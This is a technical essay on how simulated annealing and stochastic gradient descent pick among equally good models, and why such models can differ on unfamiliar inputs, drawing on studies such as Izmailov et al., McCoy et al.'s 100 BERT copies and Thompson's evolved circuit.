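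The logarithmic schedule is too slow to be practical. With c = 1, the temperature reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.05 after about 485 million, because halving the temperature squares the number of steps. Geman and Geman calculated that a picture with N = 20,000 and Δ = 1 would need e^40,000 steps to reach T = 0.5, a number with more than 17,000 digits. Their restorations took between 300 and 1,000 passes over the picture. They kept the logarithmic form but replaced the constant of 20,000 with 3 or 4, so the theorem does not cover their restorations.

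Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis consider the theory of little practical use because the constants in its bounds are so large that the analysis cannot show annealing to be better than trying every setting in turn. A random walk that moves without regard to the loss and keeps the best setting it has visited has a better guarantee for very long runs.

Many programs multiply the temperature by a constant factor at regular intervals. With a factor of 0.99, it falls from 1 to 0.1 in about 230 reductions. The result then depends on the schedule as well as on chance. For dividing a network into two parts with few links between them, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis cite differences of up to 10% in solution quality between schedules.

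Boese and Kahng, in *Simulated Annealing of Neural Networks*, question whether cooling is necessary. The convergence theorems concern the last setting the search visits, but a sensible program returns the best one it has found. They trained a small network to recognise buried nylon and wood targets from 29 microwave readings, with 50 runs for each schedule. From a starting temperature of 0.009, the average training error was 0.231 when the temperature fell to zero, 0.198 when it stayed constant and 0.234 when it doubled. The standard deviation between runs of the same schedule was about 0.08, so chance affected the error of a single run more than the choice between these schedules did.

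### Equal loss, different behaviour

If a hurried search ends in a poor local minimum, the developer can see this from the training loss and run the search again. But the training loss does not show how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs, and cooling as slowly as the theorems require would not solve this problem. Annealing accepts or rejects a change based only on its effect on the loss, which depends only on the training examples. Two settings with the same loss therefore have the same Gibbs probability at every temperature, even if they respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

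Suppose 1,000 settings of a retinal classifier share the lowest possible loss on Canon photographs, and 900 of them fail on Nikon photographs. Geman and Geman's theorem implies that a perfect annealing run is equally likely to end at any of the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of returning a classifier that fails on Nikon photographs, and running it for longer doesn't change that chance.

When parameters can vary continuously, good settings form valleys, and the search favours the valley with more room in it. Near the bottom of a valley with one parameter w, the loss is roughly L₀ + a·w²/2, where L₀ is the lowest loss in the valley and a measures how steeply the sides curve. Adding up the Gibbs probabilities over the whole valley gives a total proportional to

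exp(−L₀/T) · √(T/a)

If two valleys are equally deep, the ratio of their totals depends only on their curvature. A valley with a = 1 is ten times as likely as one with a = 100 at every temperature, so the search ends in the wider valley 91% of the time. If three parameters each have this difference in curvature, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wider valley.

A deeper valley can be more likely than a wider one, but only at low temperatures. Suppose the narrow valley in the one-parameter case is deeper by 0.01. At T = 0.01, the search is still nearly four times as likely to be in the wide valley as in the narrow one. The two are equally likely at about T = 0.0043, and at T = 0.001 the narrow valley is about 2,200 times as likely as the wide one. A search that stops cooling early may therefore end in the wider valley, with a slightly higher loss.

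Many researchers would like the search to favour roomy regions, because they hope models there do better on new data. Gripon, Löwe and Vermet (2020), in *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing*, call this "at least plausible". They study networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, where the room in a region is the number of good settings it contains. Ordinary annealing may miss a dense cluster of good settings because isolated ones elsewhere can outnumber those in the cluster. If 1.1^100 of the 1.2^100 best settings form a cluster, the search ends there about once in 6,000 runs.

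Replicated annealing changes these odds by training several copies of the network at once and adding a reward for similar weights. Three copies can be close together in k³ ways in a cluster of k minima, but in only one way at an isolated minimum, where they must be identical. Gripon and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, this difference draws the search towards the cluster. The method deliberately adds a preference that is not in the training loss, and this may or may not help on a particular kind of unfamiliar input. The search has the most room in directions where the loss stays the same however far it goes, and the training data give no information about those directions.

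### An input that is always zero

A model with two weights is enough to show the danger. It predicts

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and in every training example x₂ is zero. The second input might be a pixel in the black corner of a retinal photograph, where a new camera will later print the date. Since w₂ is always multiplied by zero, it has no effect on the training loss or on the held-out score.

Suppose each move of the search changes one weight by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing w₂ does not affect the loss, so the search accepts such a move at any temperature, including zero. If w₂ starts at zero, its standard deviation after n such moves is 0.1·√n, which is 10 after 10,000 moves.

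Every run can make the same excellent predictions in training. When the new camera sends x₂ = 1, the prediction shifts by w₂, typically about 10 up or down, and two runs with different seeds typically differ by about 14. Slower cooling increases these shifts and differences because it allows more moves. If each move changed both weights, the search would reject some moves because of w₁, and w₂ would vary less. With 2,000 of the 10,000 moves accepted, the standard deviation of w₂ would still be about 4.5.

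Gradient descent, by contrast, leaves w₂ at its starting value, because the slope of the squared loss with respect to w₂ is always zero. This slope is the average of 2(ŷ − y)·x₂ over the training examples. The starting value may be zero, but in neural networks it is usually random.

In annealing, a penalty on large weights removes the problem as the temperature falls. If the developer adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, the Gibbs distribution for w₂ is proportional to exp(−λw₂²/T), a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of √(T/(2λ)). The table uses λ = 0.01 and assumes the search has reached equilibrium at each temperature.

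| Training method | Second weight at the end |
|---|---|
| Annealing without a penalty, 10,000 moves of w₂ | random, standard deviation 10 |
| Annealing with the penalty, T = 1 | random, standard deviation 7.1 |
| Annealing with the penalty, T = 0.01 | random, standard deviation 0.71 |
| Annealing with the penalty, T = 0.0001 | random, standard deviation 0.07 |
| Gradient descent without a penalty, started at 0 | 0 |
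| Gradient descent without a penalty, random start with standard deviation 1 | random, standard deviation 1 |
| Gradient descent with the penalty, any start | approaches 0 |

If x₁² averages 1 over the training examples, this penalty reduces the useful weight w₁ by only about 1%. But by adding it, the developer in effect assumes that an input that never varied in training has no effect on the answer. That is sensible for a printed date, but if x₂ were the reading of a smoke detector that had never gone off, a weight of zero would be a predictable mistake.

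The same thing happens if both inputs vary but are always equal, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁. The training data then determine only the sum w₁ + w₂ = 2, and annealing without a penalty might return weights of 11 and −9. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and ends at 1 and 1. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the annealed model predicts 11 and the gradient descent model predicts 1, while the right answer is 2. A small penalty also leads to nearly equal weights. It makes the model's behaviour less extreme and easier to predict, but it cannot identify which input mattered.

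### Dead pixels in neural networks

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports the unused-input problem in real networks. The paper studies Bayesian neural networks, which many researchers expected to be unusually safe on unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The data turn this into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the examples well. The method then averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior instead of relying on one.

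The posterior is exactly the Gibbs distribution used in annealing, at T = 1, if the loss is the total negative log-probability of the training data plus a penalty from the prior. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, which annealing would reach as T approaches zero.

In an earlier experiment, the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained network on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. But on heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

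Izmailov and colleagues traced the failure to inputs like x₂. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black (zero) in every training image. The researchers proved that the weights attached to these "dead pixels" keep exactly their prior distribution, however much of this data there is. Each sampled network therefore has random weights there, and noise in the corners of a test image passes through them into the rest of the network. Conventional training sets these weights to zero if it includes the penalty, and otherwise leaves them at their starting values.

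The proof extends to any combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. To check this, the team added noise to test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise hardly affected the conventional network but made the Bayesian average much less accurate. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

In a linear model, averaging cancels out the random weights because positive and negative values of w₂ balance. Izmailov and colleagues note that the average prediction in such a model equals that of the single best setting. Averaging 100 of the annealed models above would reduce the standard deviation of the second weight from 10 to 1. Averaging doesn't cancel out the random weights in a network with ReLU units, because these pass on only positive values. If a ReLU unit's input is random with a mean of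 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.4, and later layers receive a signal that no training image produced.

Lowering the temperature helped less than the two-weight example would suggest. At T = 0.01, unused weights should have a tenth of their former spread. The networks improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on brightened and striped digits, with no significant gain on average across the corrupted digits. Hundreds of small random weights can still add up, and unused weights may not be the only cause of the errors. Izmailov and colleagues got better results with a more targeted change, giving the first layer a prior with very little spread in directions where the training images hardly vary. Accuracy on most of the altered images rose considerably, though on low-contrast photographs the average still did worse than conventional training.

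### Where annealing trains models

Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent, whose noise acts somewhat like a temperature. Annealing has a smaller role, and the name covers several procedures. Boese and Kahng mention its early use in Boltzmann machines, which are networks of units that switch on and off at random. Annealing helps the units settle into typical patterns, and a separate rule adjusts the weights.

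SAGRAD, a program from NIST, applies annealing to the weights themselves. Bernal and Torres-Jimenez (2025), in *SAGRAD*, describe three stages:

1. A short annealing run turns random weights into a reasonable starting point. It tries 20 rounds of 100 moves, each changing at most about 5% of the weights.
2. A gradient method takes over and lowers the loss as far as it can. If progress is too slow, the program returns to the first stage.
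3. If the gradient method gets stuck, a long annealing run of up to 1.25 million moves tries to get it out, and the gradient method finishes the job.

The first stage hardly cools. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by at most 1% in each of the 20 rounds, so it ends no lower than about 0.82. If the final loss is still too high, the user starts again with new random weights. The program therefore selects among random starts only by their training loss.

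One of its test cases shows how little that may establish. The training data were two hormone measurements from each of 21 patients with Cushing syndrome, a disorder caused by too much cortisol, and the network had to distinguish three types of the disease. With the layer sizes that Bernal and Torres-Jimenez give, it had 27 adjustable weights, more than the number of patients. They then gave it six patients of unknown type, one of whom had values of 30.0 and 0.10. Only one training patient, who had carcinoma, had a higher first value, and only two, both with adenoma, had a second value that low. The network chose the third type, bilateral hyperplasia, with an output of 1 to every printed digit. An earlier analysis of the same data gave the same classification, so the answer may be right, but no training patient had a similar combination of values to support such a confident output.

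Their other test used chemical measurements of Italian wines from three grape varieties. After training on 150 wines, the network classified 27 of 28 new ones correctly. It assigned the remaining wine to the wrong variety with an output of 0.9999997.

Annealing can also choose where another training method starts. In *Optimizing the Bounds of Neural Networks Using a Novel Simulated Annealing Method*, Tsoulos, Charilogis and Tsalikakis (2026) use it to choose the range of values that each weight may take. They score a range by drawing random networks from it and averaging their training errors, with a penalty for units whose inputs are so extreme that their outputs barely respond. Other algorithms then train the network, starting inside the chosen range. Because the score is an average, the objective favours ranges where many settings work well over those with a single excellent setting surrounded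 by bad ones.

Nielsen used annealing one level higher, to choose settings such as the network's layer sizes and the length of its training steps. Together with several other improvements, this raised accuracy from 92.07% to 93.81% with only ten training examples of each handwritten digit. Some settings reached 94.39%, but Nielsen did not count them because retraining with them didn't reliably reproduce the result. The search also used accuracy on validation images to choose settings, so those images were no longer a fresh test.

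Some methods share only the name of simulated annealing. In *Simulated Annealing in Early Layers Leads to Better Generalization*, Sarfi, Karimpour and colleagues periodically train the first layers of a network to increase the loss, then resume ordinary training. This improved results on a standard image benchmark and when the network was transferred to new tasks. But no step accepts or rejects a change with probability exp(−d/T), so the convergence theorems for simulated annealing do not apply to this method.

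### A circuit that fitted its chip

People sometimes confuse annealing with evolutionary search, another random method. Annealing alters one candidate and uses a temperature to decide whether to accept the change. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, lets the better ones produce more offspring, and mixes and mutates their descriptions. It has no temperature that leads to a Gibbs distribution, and the theorems of Geman and Geman and of Hajek do not cover it. Like annealing, it selects only by a score, and a well-known experiment from 1996 shows a possible consequence.

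In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by switching its output between 0 and 5 volts. A string of 1,800 bits described how to connect a 10-by-10 block of logic cells. The circuit had no clock, although each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

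The population started as 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the difference in output voltage between the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring of the more successful strings, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked without visible errors. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks.

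Thompson then fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without disturbing the circuit. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them still ruined the performance. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would normally exclude such effects, but the score did not penalise them.

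The circuit worked well in some unfamiliar conditions but less well in others. Although it had evolved with only two tones, it gave a steady 5 volts for every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. During evolution the chip had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Outside it, at 43°C next to a light bulb and at 23.5°C with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output was wrong for a small part of the time.

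When Thompson loaded the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this newly adapted population back to the original part of the chip, its best circuit also lost performance, but another member worked perfectly.

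As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A candidate would have to do well on all of them, so a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly, just as a few randomly placed coins made running to the end of the level a losing strategy. Thompson was not certain this would work, because even ten chips could not cover every combination of conditions.

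## Randomness in gradient training

Most current neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants, which adjust the parameters after each small batch of examples. A single step is

θ_new = θ − η · g_B(θ)

A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and g_B is its average over a batch of B examples. The learning rate η scales the step, so if the slope for a weight is 3 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.3. SGD takes every step, even one that raises the loss on the full training set, whereas annealing has an acceptance test that can reject such a step.

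### Where chance enters

A run of SGD usually involves several kinds of random choice:

- The weights start at random values. If all the units in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive the same updates and remain copies of each other.
- The computer shuffles the examples, which decides the batches and their order.
- Many pipelines alter the examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring photographs.
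- Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random share of the units at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.
- The hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of a sum matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

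A seed fixes all of these except the last. If the developer also forces the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, a second run on the same machine produces exactly the same model. But being able to reproduce a model doesn't show how it will label a photograph from a new camera.

A very small change can also determine which minimum training reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training. They trained a network for a while, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and continued training both with identical batches and arithmetic. Early in training, altering as little as one weight reliably led the two networks to different minima. Later in training, a change of that size no longer had this effect.

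Researchers tested whether two networks had reached the same minimum by measuring how far the training loss rose along the straight line between their weights. A large rise, called a high barrier, means that the minima are separate. The networks may still behave identically, because reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not the function. A barrier in the training loss also does not show how either network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

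Networks were less sensitive if they were wider or shallower, or if the learning rate increased more gradually at the start of training, but none of these measures removed the effect. Pre-trained networks, which have already learned from a large general collection, were orders of magnitude more stable, though in some cases more pre-training made language models less stable. A clinic that adapts a pre-trained network to its own photographs may therefore find that its choice of seed matters little, but the adapted network still carries any effects of the random choices made in the original training run.

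### Noise as a temperature

The comparison between SGD and annealing rests on a short calculation. A batch gradient equals the gradient over all the training examples plus a random error. If C is the variance of the gradient across single examples, the error has a variance of about C/B, and one step turns it into a random displacement with variance η²C/B. Smaller steps cover less ground, so the search needs 1/η of them to travel a given distance. Over that distance the variance adds up to

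(η²C/B) · (1/η) = ηC/B

The noise therefore depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Halving the rate and doubling the batch both halve it.

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, use the slightly more exact noise scale g = η(N/B − 1), where N is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 give a noise scale of 39. Cutting the rate to a fifth lowers it to 7.8, and making the batches five times as large lowers it to 7.7. (Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, multiplies all three figures by the same factor.)

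Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, and Smith and colleagues state that this "is simulated annealing". If they are right, larger batches should have the same effect. They trained one group of networks with a learning rate that fell by a factor of five at set points, and another with a constant learning rate and batches that grew by the same factor. The training loss and test accuracy curves were almost identical. The first schedule reached 94.3% accuracy in about 80,000 steps, and the second reached 94.4% in about 29,000.

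The schedules match in average performance on held-out images. Two schedules with the same curve can still produce different networks, just as two random seeds do.

### Wide minima

Annealing at a moderate temperature favours wide valleys over narrow ones, and SGD seems to do something similar. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, derive a simple relation for a search that jitters around a minimum with zero loss at the bottom:

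average loss = (η / 4B) · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

The relation assumes a bowl-shaped minimum and noise that is stronger in steeper directions. If η/B is 0.001, noise keeps the average loss at 0.1 in a sharp minimum with a total curvature of 400, but at only 0.01 in a minimum with a total curvature of 40. Noisy training can therefore keep the loss low only in a wide minimum.

They checked this by training small networks on pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size led to wider final minima and better accuracy on validation images. Different combinations with the same ratio gave similar accuracy.

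Two networks that compute the same function can sit in minima of very different widths, so a wide minimum alone does not show that a network is safer on unfamiliar inputs. Take a network with one unit and two weights, which predicts v · max(0, u·x). It gives the same output for every x, familiar or not, with u = 1 and v = 1 as with u = 10 and v = 0.1. At a perfect fit, the total curvature of the squared loss is proportional to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp.

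Jastrzębski and colleagues accept that such sharp equivalents exist, but reply that SGD does not tend to find them. This is a fair defence of width as a rough sign of quality among networks trained in the same way. But their evidence comes from validation images from the same source as the training data, and the relation contains only the training loss.

### Where the analogy breaks down

SGD samples from the Gibbs distribution only under special conditions. Jastrzębski and colleagues derive this result by assuming that the noise is equally strong in every direction, the ratio of learning rate to batch size is tiny, and training runs for an exponentially long time. They consider these assumptions too restrictive for practical training. Ohzeki (2026), in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, also treats a falling learning rate and a growing batch as two ways of cooling the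 same process, but adds that real gradient noise is uneven and changes with the weights. Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adjusts the step for each weight separately, is further from meeting the conditions. It would need a correction term and extra noise matched to its step adjustments to sample from a Gibbs distribution, and standard Adam has neither.

The unevenness matters most for the weights that the data don't determine. In the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with x₂ always zero, annealing changed w₂ at random, while gradient descent left it at its starting value, as it would even with random batches. If the two inputs are always equal, both weights receive the same update from every batch, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ and the weights start at 0.7 and −0.3. Training brings their sum to 2 and keeps their difference at 1, so they end at 1.5 and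 0.5 whatever the order of the examples.

In this linear model, the output for an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 therefore depends only on the initial weights. In deeper networks, the effects of the initial weights and the batches are harder to separate, because the gradient for one layer depends on the weights in the others.

SGD's noise also falls to zero once a network fits every example perfectly, because all the gradients are then zero. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Mignacco and Urbani, 2021) analysed this in a one-layer network that had to separate two clouds of points. If the clouds overlapped too much for a perfect fit, the search settled into a steady state with a measurable temperature, though not a true equilibrium. If a perfect fit was possible, the temperature fell to zero without any change of schedule, and the search stopped at the edge of the region of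 perfect fits. Two copies with the same initial weights but different batches stopped at different points. Annealing at a constant temperature would have kept exploring that region until its position no longer depended on where it started.

The formula also fails for large batches, so multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by 100 can change the result, although it should have no effect under the formula. *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) shows why. The length of the first step grows with the learning rate, and beyond a critical batch size this step makes the weights larger than the noise would. The critical size grows as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent that depends on how many examples lie close to the decision boundary. In one case the exponent is one half, so four times as much data doubles the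 critical batch size. When the temperature is low enough, the noise stops mattering and SGD behaves like ordinary gradient descent on the full data. Sclocchi and Wyart solved the equations for a one-layer network and found the same three regimes in deep networks that classify images.

The analogy works better for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals so that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, study such networks with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Noise pushes the weights outwards, weight decay pulls them inwards, and their overall size settles where the two balance. If the noise is even, the directions of the weights follow a Gibbs distribution with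 temperature

T = √(ηλσ² / (2(d − 1)))

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, σ² the variance of the gradient noise and d the number of weights. Because of the square root, halving the learning rate lowers the temperature by only 29% in the long run. It halves at first, but then the weights shrink, each step turns them through a larger angle, and part of the heat returns.

Although the noise in real networks is uneven, the theory correctly predicted how the entropy of their weights, a measure of how widely the weights scatter, changes with the learning rate and weight decay. Predicting this scatter is still far from predicting what answers the networks will produce.

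### Does the optimiser or the architecture choose the function?

SGD could reach a huge number of weight settings that fit the training data, but many of them may compute nearly the same function. Researchers disagree about why the function it reaches is usually a good one. Many think gradient descent is biased towards good functions. Supporters of the volume hypothesis think good functions take up most of the space of settings that fit the data, so almost any search would find one. If they are right, the outcome of training depends much less on the random choice of weights than it appears to.

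*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) gives the volume hypothesis its most striking support. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, each time on the same 10,000 images and to zero training error. They recorded each trained network's answers on 100 test images and treated each distinct list of answers as one function, which gives about 10³⁰ possible functions. For comparison, they drew a million functions from a mathematical approximation to the distribution of random networks that fit the training data.

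The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both methods. On average, SGD made 1.88 errors on the 100 images and the random draws made 1.61. The frequent functions were also simple, in the sense that few test images lay close to a decision boundary.

A random draw can favour simple functions because they leave many weights free. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a proof for ReLU networks. Suppose a network with 10 units per layer could give all the right answers, but the developer uses one with 1,000, which has a million weights per layer. The large network can contain a copy of the small one if, in each layer, the 10,000 or so weights leading into the copied units have suitable values. Most of the other 990,000 can then take any value. Functions that need more of the weights leave fewer free, so they occupy a far smaller volume of weight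 space.

Madhow and Wang conclude that a setting drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data will probably do well on new examples if there is enough training data. The number of training examples required grows with the product of the two widths, 10 × 1,000, rather than with the full million. The result still holds when some of the labels the network has to fit are false.

### Training without gradients

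A more direct test is to train without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess and check, which draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. They also tried a search that changes weights and keeps the changes that improve the network. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

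Guess and check is practical only with tiny training sets. A random labelling of 16 images into two classes is right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each additional image doubles the attempts needed.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD had only matched guess and check because its starting weights were too large. They trained 2,000 networks by each method on 16 handwritten zeros and sevens. When they started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, it reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. Weights of that size produce large outputs, so once the network labels the training images correctly, the loss is already low, the gradients are tiny, and SGD practically stops. From a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because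 the scale of a layer does not affect which label such a network chooses.

Wider networks improved SGD's results further but barely improved those of guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves an even stronger contrast in a simplified setting, where a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. The true table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, each row and each column has its own number, and every entry is its row's number multiplied by its column's number. If the first row of a two-by-two table is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6.

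As the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data. With linear layers, this happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like unrelated random numbers, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table. Making the product deeper, rather than wider, eventually makes guess and check perfect. Peleg and Hein had seen both methods get worse with depth, so the effect of depth remains unsettled.

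Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used a method from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space corresponding to each combination of training loss and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy. On tasks that included house prices, handwritten digits and the properties of polymers, the typical weight setting at a given training loss performed at least as well on test data as networks trained by SGD. The advantage shrank as networks grew wider, and in one task it was gone at 1,000 units per layer.

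Peleg and Hein, Alexander and colleagues, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues all find that gradient training improves relative to random sampling as networks widen, which partly reconciles the two camps. They disagree about which does better at a given size, and their networks are too small to show which would do better for a large modern model. Mingard and colleagues used far more training data but relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

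### What this implies for unfamiliar inputs

Almost all of these comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to 100 ordinary digits, even if they disagree on every photograph of a house number. Madhow and Wang's guarantee also covers only new draws from the training distribution. Their uniform draw could give a dead pixel's weight any value in the allowed range. This freedom adds volume, so the argument that explains good performance on familiar inputs gives no reason to expect it on unfamiliar ones.

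A preference for simple functions should make different runs more alike, but they may all be wrong in the same way, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. In the table problem of Alexander and colleagues, gradient descent reconstructs the table correctly because the true table is simple in the same sense as the tables gradient descent tends to find. They test the reconstruction only in directions that the measurements did not determine, so their result is the closest this dispute comes to a theorem about unseen kinds of input.

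Izmailov and colleagues provide the most direct comparison under a real shift, although they average many sampled networks instead of drawing one. The sampled networks fell behind on other images besides pixelated photographs. On digits with added fog or brightness, one version of the sampled average did no better than random guessing, while an average of ten conventionally trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the sampled average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a single conventional network of the same convolutional design. But it beat the single network on a second collection of everyday photographs. Two ways of choosing weights can therefore perform almost the same on familiar inputs and very differently on unfamiliar ones, and which does better depends on the shift.

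## What repeated training runs show

The argument's third premise is that equally good models behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues compared two ways of choosing weights, and Tang compared different kinds of classifier, so the differences between their models were not due to chance alone. A direct test repeats the training with the same data, code and method, and changes only the random seed.

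### The experiment and what would count against the premise

D'Amour and colleagues turned this test into a general procedure:

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only the seed or another arbitrary detail.
2. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly the same held-out score.
3. Give all of them a stress test, for example photographs from a new camera.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores.

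Three outcomes would count against the premise. The models might differ no more on the stress test than on the held-out test. Their stress-test scores might track their held-out scores, in which case the models were never equally good, and a developer could keep the one with the best held-out score. Or the spread in stress-test scores might be no larger than chance would produce, because even equally good models rarely make the same number of mistakes on a small test set.

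Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Ten runs produce only a few of the models that a pipeline could return, and they may agree because they all fail in the same way.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran an early large experiment of this kind in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

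The copies behaved almost identically on held-out examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526.

The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. A model that uses it concludes from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

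The copies performed fairly consistently on five of HANS's six main categories, and the variation was concentrated in the sixth, the swaps. Even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing there, so all 100 shared this weakness, and chance determined how severe it was. McCoy's team also cites an earlier experiment in which most of 5,000 small networks failed to combine familiar operations in new ways, while a few succeeded.

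Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of the same 100 copies. They looked for barriers of high loss between pairs of copies, this time measuring loss on held-out examples. Barriers were low between two copies that both did well on the swaps or both did badly, and usually high between a copy that did well and one that did badly. The two groups therefore lay in separate basins of low loss. Copies in the smaller basin treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger basin took account of grammar.

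Neither basin was better on every test. Copies in the larger basin tended to use a different shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a sentence as true. From "if the artist slept, the actor ran", such a model concludes that the artist slept. A developer who chose a copy because it handled swaps well would often have received one with this fault.

Longer training would probably not have merged the groups. Juneja and colleagues followed networks as they trained on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, and again found two basins. Some networks near the boundary drifted into the larger basin, but those well inside either basin settled more firmly into it. A network's basin also predicted its behaviour on the stress test much better than the width of its minimum did. This is further evidence against using width as a sign of safety on unfamiliar inputs.

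In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) located the difference inside the networks by joining the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed when both copies came from the same group, but it fell clearly when they came from different groups and the join lay in the last quarter of the network. Copies from different groups therefore processed sentences similarly at first and diverged near the end of the network.

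Both methods need only ordinary sentences, so a developer could discover that a set of runs falls into two groups without thinking of subject-object swaps. The developer would still need to test the runs on swaps to find out which group handles them correctly. Juneja's team also found that the distribution of scores on familiar, held-out sentences differed between the basins. But the copies' scores ranged over only 1.2 points on held-out examples, compared with 66 points on the swaps.

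### Photographs, retinas and skin

D'Amour and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks of the standard ResNet-50 design on ImageNet photographs, and adapted a larger pre-trained network to ImageNet 30 times. Held-out accuracy was 75.9% for the ResNet-50 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between runs, and 86.2% for the larger ones, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

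The stress tests used severely altered copies of the held-out photographs, as well as ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | 50 standard networks: mean accuracy (standard deviation, points) | 30 larger pre-trained networks: mean accuracy (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
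| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
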